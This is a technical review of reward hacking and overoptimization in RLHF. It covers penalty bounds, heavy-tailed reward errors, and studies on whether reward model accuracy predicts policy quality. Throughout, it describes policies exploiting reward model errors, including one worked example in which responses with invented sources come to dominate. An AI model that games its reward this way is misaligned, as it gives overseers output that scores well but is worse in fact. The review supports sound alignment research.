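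$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[T] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[S] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

In the original units, the gain in score has to exceed $\sigma_S\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to guarantee an improvement in true value, where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The follow-up paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), gives $\sigma_S\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ as the strength of the penalty. In the A/B/C example, the correlation on the data is 0.78. The score rises by 1.02, but a rise of more than 1.40 is needed to guarantee an improvement. The inequality allows the true value to fall by as much as 0.47, and the actual fall is 0.43.

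*Correlated Proxies* found that policies trained with a chi-squared penalty often reached a higher true reward than those trained with a KL penalty in benchmark environments known for reward hacking. Results with the chi-squared penalty also depended less on how strong the penalty was.

### How small would the data error have to be?

If the data policy is fixed, a low enough error on its responses guarantees a low error everywhere. A type of response with probability $q$ and error $D$ contributes at least $D\sqrt{q}$ to the root mean squared error, so $D$ can't exceed that error divided by $\sqrt{q}$. This bound is useful at $q = 0.02$. But no error threshold chosen in advance is low enough for every data policy, because a type of response can have an arbitrarily large error and still keep the root mean squared error below the threshold if it is rare enough.

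If $q$ is one in a million and $D = 2.5$, the root mean squared error on the data is 0.0025, which would look very good in an evaluation. Suppose the reward model scores this type of response 2 points above every other response. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the type's odds by $e^{20}$, which raises its share to 99.8% of responses. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.2 limits that share to about 2%. A strong enough penalty can therefore work, but the strength needed depends on how rare the worst error is, which the developer doesn't know.

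A cleverer algorithm can't remove the difficulty altogether. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study methods that sample responses from a base policy, look at their scores and probabilities, and choose one. They measure regret, which is the shortfall in true reward against some better policy. For any such method, and any coverage value $C$ from 16 up to the largest possible, they prove that there is a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the base policy's responses, and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most $C$ for which the regret is at least

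$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Apart from the factor of one quarter, this has the same form as the ceiling. In the A/B/C example it comes to 0.38. The example also shows why some loss is unavoidable. Type C has a score of 2, but the average error on the data isn't enough to tell whether that score is right or C is really worth −0.5. A policy that avoids C misses the best answers if the score is right, and a policy that seeks C out gets the worst answers if C is worth −0.5.

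Some methods still do much worse than others. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection degrades once $N$ passes a critical size. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose with $N$ and then declined. The accuracy of their method, which applies a chi-squared penalty when choosing a response, didn't decline.

### What can more samples reveal?

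Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, asked how well a model learns if it is trained on examples from one distribution, weighted to resemble another. The mean squared weight turns up again. For a finite set $H$ of candidate models and $m$ training examples, the main term in their bound on the gap between the weighted training error and the true error is

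$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\,\big(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}{m}}$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. A coverage coefficient of 18 therefore calls for about 18 times as many examples for the same precision, and on pairs the factor would be 333. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so the dependence on $C$ is real. In one of their simulations, the training points had 0.3 times the spread of the target points, and the learned classifier was still wrong nearly half the time after 5,000 examples. With 0.75 times the spread, it learned quickly.

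Labels are expensive, but responses without labels cost a developer of language models very little. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine what such unlabelled samples are worth. They start from an earlier bound for classifiers:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{Err}_{\text{old}}(h) + d + \lambda$$

The distance $d$ measures how much the two distributions differ in the probability they assign to regions where candidate models disagree, and unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest total error that any single candidate achieves across the two distributions, and estimating it requires labels from the new distribution.

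They prove that neither term can be dropped, even if the correct label for every input stays the same. Their simplest construction puts the old inputs on the odd points of a fine grid, all with label 0, and the new inputs on the even points. The threshold rules in the candidate set barely separate the two distributions, so $d$ is tiny. But the even points could all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the training data doesn't indicate which. For any learning algorithm, one of the two labellings gives an error of at least one half with probability at least one half. In the A/B/C example, unlabelled samples would show that invented sources had gone from 2% of responses to 60%, but not whether the reward model was right to score those responses so highly.

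*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) describes settings where, under stronger assumptions, unlabelled samples can still provably reduce the number of labels required. But the total number of samples has to grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, which is discouraging when the inputs are texts.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The bounds so far require the mean squared error on the data to be finite and known. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider how the errors are distributed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the reward under the base policy is heavy-tailed, then for any reward target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget.

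The construction moves a small probability $c/t$ onto responses with reward above $t$, which raises the average reward by at least about $c$. The KL divergence from the base policy is at most about $(c/t)\ln(1/p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the base policy's probability of a reward above $t$. For a heavy tail, this bound shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Suppose $p_t = t^{-3}$. Giving 1% probability to rewards above 1,000 raises the average by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Giving 0.01% to rewards above 100,000 raises it by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.002 nats. With an exponential tail, $p_t = e^{-t}$, the first move would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

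If the heavy tail comes from the errors and true quality has a light tail, these policies are hardly better than the base policy despite their huge rewards. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on its dynamics. A LessWrong post on the same result, *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, suggests capping the ratio between the new and old probabilities of any response. If this ratio never exceeds $W$, the average error on the new policy's samples can't exceed $W$ times the average absolute error on the data, however heavy the tail is.

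### Are these worst cases realistic?

The worst-case bound allows for errors chosen by an adversary, but reward models aren't built by adversaries. When errors are well-behaved, the bound is very loose. The table compares the A/B/C example with best-of-N selection in the noise model used earlier, where true reward and noise are independent and normal with variance 1.

| Case | KL (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Ceiling on average error | Actual average error |
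|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B/C | 1.81 | 18.3 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| Best-of-16, normal noise | 1.84 | 8.3 | 2.87 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-1,000, normal noise | 5.91 | 500 | 22.4 | 2.3 |

For normal errors a small KL divergence really is protective. A standard inequality states that, for any $t > 0$,

$$t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\epsilon] \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{data}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\exp(t\epsilon)]$$

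If the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and the best choice of $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\epsilon] \le \sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For best-of-1,000 this limit is 3.4, which is much closer to the true value than 22.4. In the A/B/C example the limit would be about 0.7, and the mean error under the policy exceeds it, even though no single error exceeds 2.5. An error of 2.5 is seven standard deviations from the mean in that example. It occurs about once in fifty responses, whereas a normal distribution would produce one about once in a trillion. So a few large, rare errors are enough to defeat a KL penalty, even if the error distribution isn't heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense.

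There is some evidence that tails are light. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, while its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the base policy, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they describe scores, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. A sample of 16,000 is also too small to reveal much about mistakes that occur once in a million responses.

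Smoothness would also limit the error on policy samples. If similar responses always had similar errors, a rare response close to many common ones would have a small error too, and the odd-and-even construction would be impossible. Language probably does not meet this condition in any simple sense, since inserting "not" into a correct answer barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. A reward model may well respond more to meaning than to wording, but the bounds do not show how much more, so that has to be measured.

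Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. Independence is the assumption with the least support. Errors that merely average zero at every level of quality are not enough for the result. In their counterexample, quality is normally distributed, the scores of mediocre responses are noisy, and those of very good and very bad responses are exact. The highest scores then come only from mediocre responses, so selecting for them yields average quality.

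Kwa and colleagues think gold reward most likely fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because errors and quality are dependent. In their view, responses that a reward model greatly overrates tend to have features that make them bad. They leave open the possibility that Gao and colleagues' reward models instead had heavier tails than the open models Kwa and colleagues tested.

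## Does accuracy on a fixed test set predict how good the trained policy will be?

Developers can seldom train a policy with every reward model they are considering, so they usually choose by static accuracy. To test whether this works, researchers measure the static accuracy of several reward models, optimize a policy against each, and check whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies. They report the result as a correlation, either of the values (Pearson) or of the rank orders (Spearman). A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that accuracy doesn't help predict policy quality.

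Accuracy on a fixed test set predicts the outcome fairly well when some of the reward models are much worse than others, or when the developer uses them for best-of-N selection. It is a weak predictor among decent reward models used in reinforcement learning, where higher accuracy sometimes goes with a worse policy.

### Ten reward models taking turns as the gold model

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* has the most controlled design. The ten reward models with different shares of flipped labels, mentioned earlier, all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that also served as the initial policy. Each took a turn as the gold model, which gives 90 pairings of proxy and gold model. Accuracy was the proxy's rate of agreement with the gold model on responses from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The researchers then optimized one policy against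 the proxy and another against the gold model, with the same settings, and computed

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is a policy's average gold reward and $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. A value of 1 means that the proxy did as well as the gold model itself would have done, and a negative value means that optimization made the policy worse.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.753 for best-of-N selection with $N = 1{,}280$, and 0.610 for PPO without a KL penalty. The researchers also ranked the policies and averaged the reciprocal of the rank of the most accurate proxy's policy. Always ranking first would give 1, and always ranking second would give 0.5. The averages were 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO.

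The PPO correlation of 0.610 is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. In an appendix that varies the KL penalty for the same reward models, the correlation is only 0.484 at zero penalty, nominally the same setting. It rises to 0.669 at a penalty of 0.05 and falls to 0.627 at 0.10. Keeping the policy close to its starting point might well make the outcome easier to predict, but the gap between the two zero-penalty figures is wide enough that much of the rise could be chance. The most accurate reward model was also less likely to train the best policy at the higher penalties, where the average reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38.

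Static accuracy can't determine the outcome by itself because it stays the same when the proxy and gold reward models are swapped. If reward models A and B agree on 80% of a fixed set of pairs, each has 80% accuracy measured against the other. Swapping them does change the outcome, and the 90 results showed no obvious symmetry. On-policy accuracy doesn't have this limitation, because optimizing against A and optimizing against B lead to different policies, which write different responses.

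Random label flips are an artificial source of error, and real reward models probably differ in more systematic ways. The researchers also used best-of-N selection to compare reward models that differed in size or in how much of the training data they had seen. Accuracy predicted the outcome much better in the first comparison, where the models shared their training data. The researchers suggest that the models in the second comparison were too similar in accuracy. A developer choosing from a shortlist of good reward models has the same problem, because their accuracies are also close together.

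### Would responses from the policy itself make a better test?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that building the test set from responses by the model about to be optimized didn't reliably make accuracy a better predictor of the trained policy's quality, though this is an obvious remedy if errors depend on where the responses come from.

| Source of the test responses | Correlation with best-of-N outcome | Correlation with PPO outcome |
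|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's own mixture | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the initial policy) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

For PPO, responses from the initial policy gave the highest correlation in the table, but their lead over RewardBench's mixture is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.05. For best-of-N, the same kind of responses gave the lowest correlation.

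The researchers sampled these responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct before optimization, not from the trained policies. For PPO, the experiment therefore measured accuracy at the first step of training, and it leaves open whether accuracy on the current policy's responses would have predicted the outcome better. It does show that sampling once from the starting model is not a substitute for sampling repeatedly from the policy as it changes.

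The best-of-N result is harder to explain. The initial policy writes every candidate, so the test responses came from the right distribution, yet they were worse predictors than a mixture of responses from other models. Too few test pairs is probably not the reason, since raising the number of responses per prompt from two to five increased the best-of-N correlation only from 0.635 to 0.656. RewardBench's pairs may separate good reward models from bad ones more sharply because they differ more clearly in quality than two similar samples do.

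Another experiment in the same work suggests that the quality of the test responses matters more than where they came from. The researchers ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward, then built test pairs by taking the preferred and rejected responses from chosen ranks. Accuracy predicted PPO outcomes best when the preferred response ranked near the top and the rejected one in the middle. For best-of-N, the most predictive pairs combined a middling response with a poor one. The researchers propose that PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, to where nearly all its responses are good by the gold model's standard, so the reward model has to tell good responses from very good ones. If so, the trained policy's responses do matter, but highly ranked responses from any source can partly substitute for them.

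### High benchmark scores and poor training results

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on a larger and more varied collection of reward models. For best-of-16 selection, they generated 16 responses to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The prompts came from seven evaluations, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it selected.

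That result is strong, but the setting was favorable. Malik and colleagues also tried generating the 16 responses with stronger models, but too many were then correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less. They settled on the weaker model because its responses varied more. The benchmark may be less informative for a developer whose policy is already strong.

They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine evaluation tasks. Five of the runs show the pattern:

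| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

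The last two columns average over different tasks, so values can only be compared within each column. The reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by 0.4 points, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by 6.1.

Malik and colleagues call the reward model in the top row "off-policy" and most of the Tulu-based ones "on-policy". These labels describe lineage, meaning whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same fine-tuned model. They don't indicate whose responses were in the test set, and none of the benchmark scores is an on-policy accuracy in the sense defined earlier. Even "another lineage" is a fairly mild mismatch, since the Llama and Tulu models are both fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

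In the best-of-16 column, the Llama-based reward model was the best of all 17 at picking among responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that PPO started from. So it judged the initial policy's responses well, and the problem must have come from something specific to training. Its errors may have grown as the policy changed, or its scores may have made a poor training signal for another reason, such as varying too little between responses. The 17 runs don't show which explanation is right. Malik and colleagues found that the gap persisted with a weaker KL penalty.

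Policies also did worse when the reward model and PPO were trained on different prompts. Two reward models with the right lineage were trained only on the Skywork preference data, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. The reward models scored 66.7 and 65.6 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them reached only 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the prompts, though the two datasets also differ in their responses and labels. Both reward models were also mediocre at best-of-16, so some of their weakness was present before PPO began.

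How well the benchmark predicts PPO results depends heavily on which runs are included. Over all 17, the Pearson correlation is about 0.72. But three of the reward models scored between 6 and 42 because Malik and colleagues had deliberately spoiled them with flipped labels. Without those three, the correlation is about −0.72, while the correlation with best-of-16 results over the same 14 is still 0.66. The negative correlation comes mostly from the few Llama-based reward models in the set, so it shouldn't be treated as a general rule. Among the nine unspoiled reward models that matched the policy in both lineage and prompts, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7, which left very little variation to predict.

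That flatness may be partly due to the method. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint across several training settings, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed would look the same in these results as one that held steady. Developers can also stop at the peak if they have good independent evaluations, but not by watching only the reward model's score.

### Why is best-of-N easier to predict than PPO?

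Accuracy and best-of-N selection depend only on the order of a reward model's scores, but PPO also depends on their size, because a response with a larger advantage has more weight in the policy update. Two reward models that rank every response identically therefore have the same accuracy and pick the same best-of-N winners, but PPO can train different policies with them if, for example, one spaces the highest scores further apart.

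PPO also feeds errors back into the policy. Suppose a reward model overrates a confident tone. Best-of-16 picks from 16 responses written by the initial policy, and even the most confident of them won't be very unusual. PPO makes a confident tone more likely in the next batch, rewards the most confident responses there, and repeats this thousands of times. The policy may end up with a style that was extremely rare in the initial policy's responses and absent from the test set. Best-of-N can't compound errors this way, and even at $N = 1{,}280$ its divergence from the initial policy is at most about 6.2 nats.

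Training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's behavior on others, because the policy uses the same weights for all prompts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* provides some evidence of this. A reward model's accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on math prompts under best-of-N, but only 0.15 under PPO. Under PPO, accuracy on safety prompts correlated more strongly with the outcome on math prompts (0.31). So the reward model that is most accurate on math won't necessarily produce a better math policy under PPO.

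Finally, PPO results vary with hyperparameters and random seeds. This noise lowers any correlation, and would do so even if the policy never left the region where the reward model is accurate. The gap between best-of-N and PPO is therefore not due only to shifting responses.

### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) make a more direct comparison, using creative writing, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models were judges, which are language models that read two stories and name the better one. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others answered immediately. The gold model was a judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on pairs of Reddit stories with readers' votes as labels, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labeled more pairs of human-written stories, which the researchers used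 to train and test judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the terms used here, the data policy was the people who wrote the Reddit stories.

On the static test, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct-answer judges at every size. The researchers then trained policies with online DPO, in which the current policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and DPO updates the policy on that choice. In seven of the eight combinations of policy size and judge size, the policy trained by the direct-answer judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by direct-answer judges.

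One of the runs with a reasoning judge is a clear case of overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the gold model fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared.)

Accuracy did not reliably predict policy quality even between checkpoints of a single reasoning judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several stages of its training and trained policies with each version. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but training with the earlier version produced the better policy. They present this as an illustration, and it can't show much more without repeated runs.

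The main result has more serious limitations, most of which the researchers raise themselves. The direct-answer judges learned by imitating labels and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show that reasoning was the cause. Resampling the comparisons gave 95% intervals that excluded zero in only five of the eight combinations, and those intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

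The choice of gold model matters even more, because it was itself a direct-answer judge from the same model family as the smaller direct-answer judges and may share their tendencies on unfamiliar stories. In that case, some of the apparent advantage would reflect agreement between similar models. No people rated the stories, but Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two types of policy. It preferred the story from the direct-answer side in 42 of them, or 52.5%, with an interval of 42% to 63%, which is compatible with a modest advantage or none.

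Repetition across the stories is another reason for caution. In one combination, 94% of the stories from the direct-answer side's best checkpoint began with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others open the same way, so the gold rating could stay high.

Accuracy still distinguished an untrained judge from a trained one, but it did not identify the better of two good judges. Training the 4-billion-parameter direct-answer judge on the gold labels roughly doubled its policy's peak rating, from 476 with the off-the-shelf model to 961. Larger direct-answer judges also tended to train better policies, even when the judge was bigger than the policy.

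### What did human voters prefer?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes for the final evaluation, whereas the studies discussed so far used another model or an automatic test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the responses. The researchers built a preference dataset from each reward model's scores and trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each dataset with DPO. They then compared the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses, and collected 12,190 votes.

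A reward model's accuracy on earlier human preferences between responses from 20 different models predicted how voters rated the trained policies better than any other measure the researchers tried. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. The researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for doing well on RewardBench, so the scores had a narrow range, which makes a weak or even negative correlation less surprising. Still, developers choosing from the top of a leaderboard also have to choose among models with similar scores. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that voters rated slightly below the untrained Llama model, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

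With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures across many types of prompt, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be higher than its true value, just as the winner's score does in best-of-N selection.

Frick and colleagues' training method probably also favored static accuracy. Each reward model scored one batch of responses from the initial policy, and training used that fixed dataset, so the reward models never had to judge what the policies wrote later. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may cause more overoptimization and place different demands on a reward model. The runs by Malik and colleagues support this warning. Preference Proxy Evaluations also gave the Llama-based reward model, which barely improved its policy, a higher score than the Tulu-based one, which improved its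 policy by 6.1 points.

### Can a better test set close the gap?

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for test sets that reveal how a reward model will behave under optimization. They worked with 14 open reward models on mathematics, where a correct answer can serve as the gold standard. For each reward model they ran best-of-N selection with $N$ up to 1,024 and fitted two curves against $x = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$: the true reward $f(x)$ and the reward model's own score $g(x)$. Their measure of overoptimization is the area between the curves, relative to the area under the true one:

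$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ marks the end of the range. A value near 0 means that the score and the true reward rise together. The measure predicted how well each reward model did in PPO, with $r^2$ above 0.7 ($r^2$ is the squared correlation, or the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for). But computing it takes more than 500,000 model calls for each reward model, so they tested which of 16 cheaper designs for a test set would track it.

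Accuracy on the math portion of RewardBench barely predicted policy quality, with $r^2$ of 0.03 or less. This portion pairs human-written solutions with wrong answers from GPT-4. The human solutions average 219 tokens, compared with 407 when a model rewrites them step by step, so a reward model can tell them from GPT-4's answers by length and style without checking the math. When Kim and colleagues put the correct solutions into a model's style and drew the wrong ones from a variety of models, $r^2$ rose to between 0.60 and 0.82, depending on the policy and the gold standard. It reached 0.84 to 0.94 when they used three correct and three incorrect solutions from various models for each problem and gave credit only if every correct solution outscored every incorrect one.

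None of these test sets needed responses from the policy being trained. Taking wrong answers from many models worked better than taking them from any single model, which fits the earlier finding that RewardBench's mix of models' responses predicted best-of-N outcomes better than one model's responses did. A varied test set probably contains more of the kinds of mistakes a policy might start making, even if it has few examples of each.

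The benchmark design that tracked overoptimization most closely was not the best predictor of PPO results. One design had an $r^2$ of about 0.9 with $\gamma$ but 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached 0.83 with PPO results. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law and advise against tuning a benchmark to $\gamma$ alone. They may be right, but with 14 reward models, a difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance. They also point out that all-or-nothing credit tests strict ranking, while PPO depends more on a stable training signal. Scores that gave partial credit for each correctly ordered pair tracked $\gamma$ less closely.

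Few later benchmarks seem to have been checked this way. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists newer tests for long documents, personal preferences and images, but mentions checks against downstream results only for Preference Proxy Evaluations and RewardBench 2. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) is an exception. Its benchmark tests reward models for search agents that must support their answers with evidence from several sources. The researchers trained one agent with the more accurate of two reward models and another with the less accurate one. An independent judge rated 40% of the first agent's attempts at least 5 out of 7, up from 19% before training. The second agent also improved, but its share was about ten points lower. The researchers take this as evidence that the benchmark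 predicts training results, although a benchmark with no predictive value would still rank two reward models correctly half the time.

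## What happens to reward errors during training, and which of them matter?

An experimenter can track a reward model's errors during training by comparing its scores with a gold model's or, if the task has one, with an answer key. In the best-known experiments with a gold model, the errors grew until they outweighed the benefit of further optimization, but they hardly grew in a recent experiment with an answer key.

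### How the gap widens as the policy moves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. They found that one formula fitted best-of-N selection and another fitted reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula using results for $N$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results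 for $N$ up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure. Its slope is infinite at the start, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

The reward model's own score eventually rose roughly in proportion to $d$. In best-of-N selection, the average error on the selected responses therefore has one part that grows with $d$ and another that grows with $d^2$. Gao and colleagues attribute the first part to regressional Goodhart, which means selecting responses that the reward model happens to overrate. They attribute most of the second to extremal Goodhart, which means moving to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the second part shrank. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ barely depended on the reward model's size.

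Gao and colleagues also tried a policy with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between score and gold reward was nearly the same, even though one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the reward model sooner. They also trained policies with a KL penalty. For a given divergence, these policies had higher scores but no more gold reward, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They caution that the result for the penalty may depend on their training settings.

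Later work has extended the formulas in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The other direction is the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

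$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial policy can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide the choice.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the highest gold reward that each reward model reached grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000. The fit accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation, although plain $\log M$ did about as well for the smallest reward models. Extra data is therefore a weak remedy. If the curve continues, another tenfold increase in comparisons would add only about 30% of what the first 500-fold increase added. The design limits the result in two ways. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the largest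 dataset also had 500 times as many prompts as the smallest. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the experiments covered only responses that this model had already written.

### From one preference dataset to another

An easier way to study shift is to train a reward model on one preference dataset and test it on another. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) did this early on in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability to Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift*. They found that accuracy fell with both unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses, and that reward models were more sensitive to unfamiliar responses. They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is correct.

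In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels. They trained a teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters on correct labels, had it label new pairs, and trained a student with 8 billion parameters on those labels. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, and tested each student on its own dataset and the other two of the same kind.

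The average student trained in the ordinary way was 1.01 percentage points less accurate on its own dataset than a model of the same size trained on correct labels. On other datasets, the shortfall was 6.37 points. The teacher's mistakes accounted for only 1.15 of those points, so the other 5.2 would have remained even if the training dataset had correct labels. Held-out accuracy on the training dataset was also a poor guide to which training method would transfer better. Llama students trained in the ordinary way on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, beat their teacher by 1.7 points on HelpSteer3 and by 1.5 on Anthropic Helpful. Students trained with a variant that encouraged confident predictions fell 2.1 points below the teacher on HelpSteer3 but beat it by 8.1 on Anthropic Helpful.

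Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning pulls the model's internal representations toward features peculiar to one dataset. They tested a penalty that keeps these representations close to those of the original language model, and it reduced the average shortfall on other datasets by less than one point, to 5.45 points. Most of the remaining shortfall has another cause. The datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and annotators all at once, so part of the 5.2 points may be disagreement between annotators about which responses are better. The researchers also didn't optimize a policy against these reward models to produce the test responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much more accuracy the reward models would lose during training.

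### A reward that stayed calibrated

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, checked every response that a policy generated during training. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, which they trained to solve competition mathematics problems from MATH. A judge with about 26 billion parameters classified each response as "correct" or "incorrect" without access to the reference answer, and the probability it assigned to "correct" was the reward.

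Agnihotri and Kapoor made two adjustments to turn the judge's raw output into a usable probability. Because a judge may favor whichever option comes first, they asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then fitted a two-parameter correction to 1,024 labeled responses from four other language models, and froze it. Training ran for 100 steps with 256 responses per step, or 25,600 in total. The software compared each response with the answer key and recorded the result, but the policy never received it.

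The main measure was expected calibration error, which sorts responses into ten groups by predicted probability and averages the difference between the predicted and actual share of correct answers in each group. If a judge gives a group of answers a probability of 0.8 and 70% of them are right, the difference for that group is 0.1. The judge's calibration error was 0.074. A comparison judge, used to train another policy, was built on the same underlying language model but took its probability directly from the model's next-token prediction. Its calibration error was 0.141.

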